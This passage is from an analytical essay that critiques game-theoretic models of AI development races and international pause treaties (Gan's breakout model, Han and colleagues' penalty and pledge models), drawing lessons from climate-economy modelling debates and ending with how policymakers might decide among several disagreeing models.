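The most striking inputs, including an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain about both and gave them "for the sake of example". The next table gives the sources of these and other inputs and shows how each affects the 18.9 months. The dates for other values of control are calculated from Gan's formulas, and the rest are Gan's own results.

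| Input | Value | Source | Last month of cooperation if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Example from the AI Futures Project | 19.1 if the takeoff takes 36 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Same example | No change, because the game uses separate risks |
| Follower's catch-up time | 12 months | Estimate by the AI Futures Project | 8.0 if it is 9.1 months |
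| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed | 10.9 if it doubles every 3 months |
| Time needed to restart | None | Assumed | 14.8 if it takes one month |
| Leader's share of control after a race | 50% | Chosen | 10.8 if it is 55% |
| Value of control to each government | 4 | Chosen | About 30 if it is 3, about 12 if it is 6 |

The two inputs readers are most likely to dispute hardly affect the main result, and most of the inputs that do affect it were chosen by hand. Gan writes that no evidence guides one of these, the value of control. If that value were 2 instead of 4, a government would gain nothing from a successful breakout, and the agreement would need no monitoring.

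The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed becomes important when Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those from the takeoff model. A race then carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the threat to restart is no longer believable. A government that restarted would recover control worth 2 but have only a 20% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so its expected gain would be 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would lose from the extra development alone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails at month 0.1.

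### Which of Gan's conclusions survive

Gan proves that the follower's catch-up time keeps falling towards zero if its research capacity grows while both frontiers stay frozen. The proof does not use the chosen payoffs, so the mechanism holds even if those are wrong. The AI Futures Project warns of a related danger, that computing power left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the same argument. These sources are not independent, since Gan built on the AI Futures Project's work, but the reasoning is simple enough to check without trusting any of them.

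The qualitative result that an agreement gets harder to sustain over time holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that computing power keeps growing. The Lucas critique applies directly to this condition because companies buy chips partly to do the research that the treaty would forbid, so they might buy fewer during a pause. Gan says that a pause could change investment but keeps the growth rate fixed in the model. If computing power doubled once a year after the pause began, the same equations would allow cooperation for as long as the game applies, which is about 27 months.

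Monitoring might also get cheaper or more difficult. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, ask whether enforcement fails once dangerous training runs become small enough to hide, which would end an agreement sooner. A realistic monitoring cost would have to come from studies like *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which examines how states could check one another's compliance under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. With the takeoff model's own risks, an agreement gets easier for the first six months and then harder, so the direction can reverse even within Gan's framework.

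The ranking of policies is even weaker. Gan also compares policies the leader could adopt alone while the follower races. The results depend on whether the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the final milestone or continues until both have reached it.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first arrival | If it continues until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
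| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The pause is the best of these policies under the first assumption, but under the second it is barely better than racing, and the strictest limit on research is best. The ceiling on risk doesn't help in either column, although the AI Futures Project calls a ceiling of this kind its best guess at the ideal regime. In Gan's model, the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which lets an unregulated follower catch up. But the AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China sped up, while Gan's ceiling never changes. The table is therefore a good reason to ask how a domestic rule would respond to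 a foreign rival, but it doesn't show that risk ceilings are a bad idea.

Negotiators can use the formula behind the 6.89-month threshold to see which quantities to compare, but the number itself can't be applied to Plan A. Plan A would pause AI at about the level of top human experts, while Gan's example pauses it at the Automated Coder. In the model, research at the top-expert level is ten times as fast for the same computing power.

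The threshold also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats passing the frozen leader as decisive. If all that matters is who reaches the final milestone first, the follower gains nothing by cheating. When the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still gets there first, in month 39.6.

Gan offers the date only as an illustration. Gan also says that mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so the model shows that an agreement could hold, but not that governments would choose one. The paper states these limits prominently, and they are about right. Quoting the 18.9 months without them makes a stronger claim than Gan did.

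### Blanket penalties and voluntary pledges

Race models also produce policy advice. Two follow-ups to the original model of Han and colleagues address whether a regulator should punish all unsafe work or let developers make binding promises.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival by also slowing themselves. Suppose punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race, so safe behaviour spreads even when the risk of disaster is only 25%. At that risk, two unsafe developers would each earn about 56 a round, while two safe ones each earn 50. The paper uses "over-regulation" for this kind of loss, which here is about 11%.

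Rewards, which speed up a safe rival, don't have this side effect. Han and colleagues therefore consider them the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and prefer penalties when the risk is clearly high. But developers that reward rivals always do worse than safe developers that don't, so rewarding never becomes common. When both tools are available, penalties usually displace rewards.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge that two developers can make to each other to work safely. Either the honest partner or an outside institution slows down anyone who breaks the promise. Developers that never pledge can work unsafely without penalty. In the simulations, unsafe work dominates when the risk is low and safe work dominates when it is high, which is what developers as a group prefer in each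 case.

This works because of the payoffs. In a short race, two developers that have pledged earn 50 each per round. A developer that is willing to pledge switches to Unsafe if its rival refuses, so each developer in a pair without a pledge earns 75(1 − p), where p is the risk of disaster. Ignoring cheats and the small cost of pledging, developers do better by pledging when 75(1 − p) is less than 50. This happens when the risk is above about 33%, the same threshold above which developers as a group do better with safety. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk, because developers decide for themselves whether to pledge.

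The result therefore depends on a threat to abandon safety whenever a rival won't promise it. If willing developers stayed Safe regardless, a rival that refused to pledge would win the whole prize and face no penalty, and the original dilemma would return. A footnote reports similar outcomes for such a version, but according to their captions, those extra runs changed a different strategy, the one that pledges and then cheats. A reviewer should ask for a run in which willing developers stay Safe whether or not their rivals pledge. A company's promise to be safe only as long as its rivals promise too may be realistic, but most people wouldn't call it a safety commitment.

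The pledge model also has perfect detection. Every broken promise is visible in the next round, and the institution punishes it at no cost. We can estimate how much detection the result needs. A lone cheat among honest pledgers wins 150(1 − p) a round if nobody catches it. If getting caught costs it the race, cheating stops paying when the chance of getting caught is above

1 − 1/(3(1 − p)).

The detection rate needed to deter violations is about 49% when the risk of disaster is 34%, 33% when the risk is 50%, and zero when the risk is above 67%, because the risk alone is then enough to deter them. So detection doesn't have to be perfect, but a regulator would need to know whether it could catch a third or a half of violations before the race was over.

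The definition of welfare is a bigger problem. As in the original model, welfare includes only developers' payoffs, and in a disaster the risk-taker loses its own earnings but nobody else is harmed. Suppose a disaster harms outsiders as much as the developer. The risk above which safety is better for everyone then falls from 33% to 17%, but developers still don't pledge until the risk reaches 33%, because they consider only their own losses. Between those two levels, the voluntary scheme leaves everyone working unsafely, and blanket penalties would do better. At a risk of 25%, harm to outsiders equal to a third of the developer's loss is enough to offset the welfare lost to over-regulation.

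Outsiders may also benefit when new products arrive sooner, a benefit the models also leave out, so the correction could go the other way for a useful and fairly harmless technology. Han and colleagues show that blanket penalties can leave developers worse off and that a pledge can avoid this, but not that voluntary commitments are better for the public. Regulators should not use the models to choose between the two before estimating the harm to people outside the race. The response to penalties also needs testing, since the volunteers in the race experiment barely reacted to a higher risk of losing everything.

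### The argument over climate-economy models

Economists have argued for years about models with similar weaknesses. Climate-economy models link growth, emissions, warming and damage to calculate, for example, how much harm one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. In 2013 Robert Pindyck asked what such models tell us about policy and answered "very little". He argued that some inputs, such as the rate at which the models discount future harm, were arbitrary but had huge effects, and that the equations for damage had no basis in theory or data. He also argued that the models provided no information about a climate catastrophe, which mattered most, and that their exact results created a false impression of knowledge.

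Much of this applies to Gan's model. The value of control and the cost of monitoring have the same role in it as the damage equations, and its result has three significant figures.

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, make a broader criticism. They use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true and the share of runs that produce an outcome is its real probability. They distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can test the same model hundreds of times, from "climate-like" tasks, where the answer comes too late or only once. In a climate-like task, the model's results can't reveal what it leaves out. Before the 2008 banking collapse, for instance, the standard models at many central banks had no financial sector, which may have made such a collapse impossible in them. Similarly, no third country can break the pause in Gan's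 game.

Predicting next year's benchmark scores is a fairly weather-like task, while predicting a takeoff or the effects of a treaty is a climate-like one. For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts state openly how far they trust the model. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Climate models produced a range that contained 90% of their results for global temperature in 2100, but the report gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a bigger change than years of refining the models would probably have made.

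The hand adjustments to the AI Futures Project's dates serve the same purpose. An adjusted forecast is most useful when it is published alongside the unadjusted one, so that readers can score the model and the judgment separately.

Joshua Epstein, one of the builders of Sugarscape, gave the usual reply to such criticism in 2008, arguing that anyone who predicts what a policy will do is already using a model, and that if this model exists only in their head, nobody can check its assumptions or logic. A minister who rejects Gan's model still has to assume how quickly a rival could catch up. The model at least shows that this assumption matters more than the length of the takeoff.

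Epstein's argument is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make their numbers reliable. An explicit guess is better than a hidden one only if people treat it as a guess. Pindyck would instead ask experts directly about catastrophic outcomes, but their reasoning is harder to inspect. Thompson and Smith take a sensible middle position. They would keep using models as far as tests or well-founded judgment support them, and they reject the excuse that a misleading model is the best one available. Working with humanitarian charities, they found that forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, which gave the charities time to act. Where a forecast contains little information, they plan to tell the charities to decide on other grounds.

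### Using several doubtful models in one decision

A government will often face several models that disagree, none of which has passed every test. Averaging them may not give a real probability. Thompson and Smith see no clear reason why a collection of imperfect models should produce one, and the average also depends on which models people happened to build.

It is usually better to start with the decision and work out how likely a danger must be for each option to be worth its cost. Suppose one takeoff model puts the chance that a pause will be needed at 10% and another puts it at 60%. If preparing inspectors costs 1 and would save 20 when a pause is needed, it is worth doing at any chance above 5%, so both models support it. If the pause itself costs 30 and would save 100, it is worth doing only above 30%, so only the second model supports it. The average of the two estimates is 35%, which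 favours the pause. If someone publishes a close copy of the first model, the average drops to about 27% and the advice reverses, even though the copy adds no new information. Models that share their main inputs should therefore count as one.

Some policies pass this test under nearly every model. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. Both approaches suit a period when takeoff models disagree, but a government that expects the evidence to become clear before a fast takeoff begins may wait too long.

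Whether a pause in AI development is worth the risk depends on which takeoff model is right, at least if computing power accumulates during the pause. Forethought points out that if a takeoff is already almost certain to end in catastrophe, a faster one after a failed pause can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the chips accumulated during the pause could cause the explosion it was meant to avoid.

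The terms of the treaty can reduce this dependence. Limits on new chips would slow the fall in response time. Gan suggests a standard for detection that tightens over time, or an earlier restart date. Negotiators could tie that standard to the computing power that inspectors count, so they wouldn't have to agree in advance on how fast computing power will grow.
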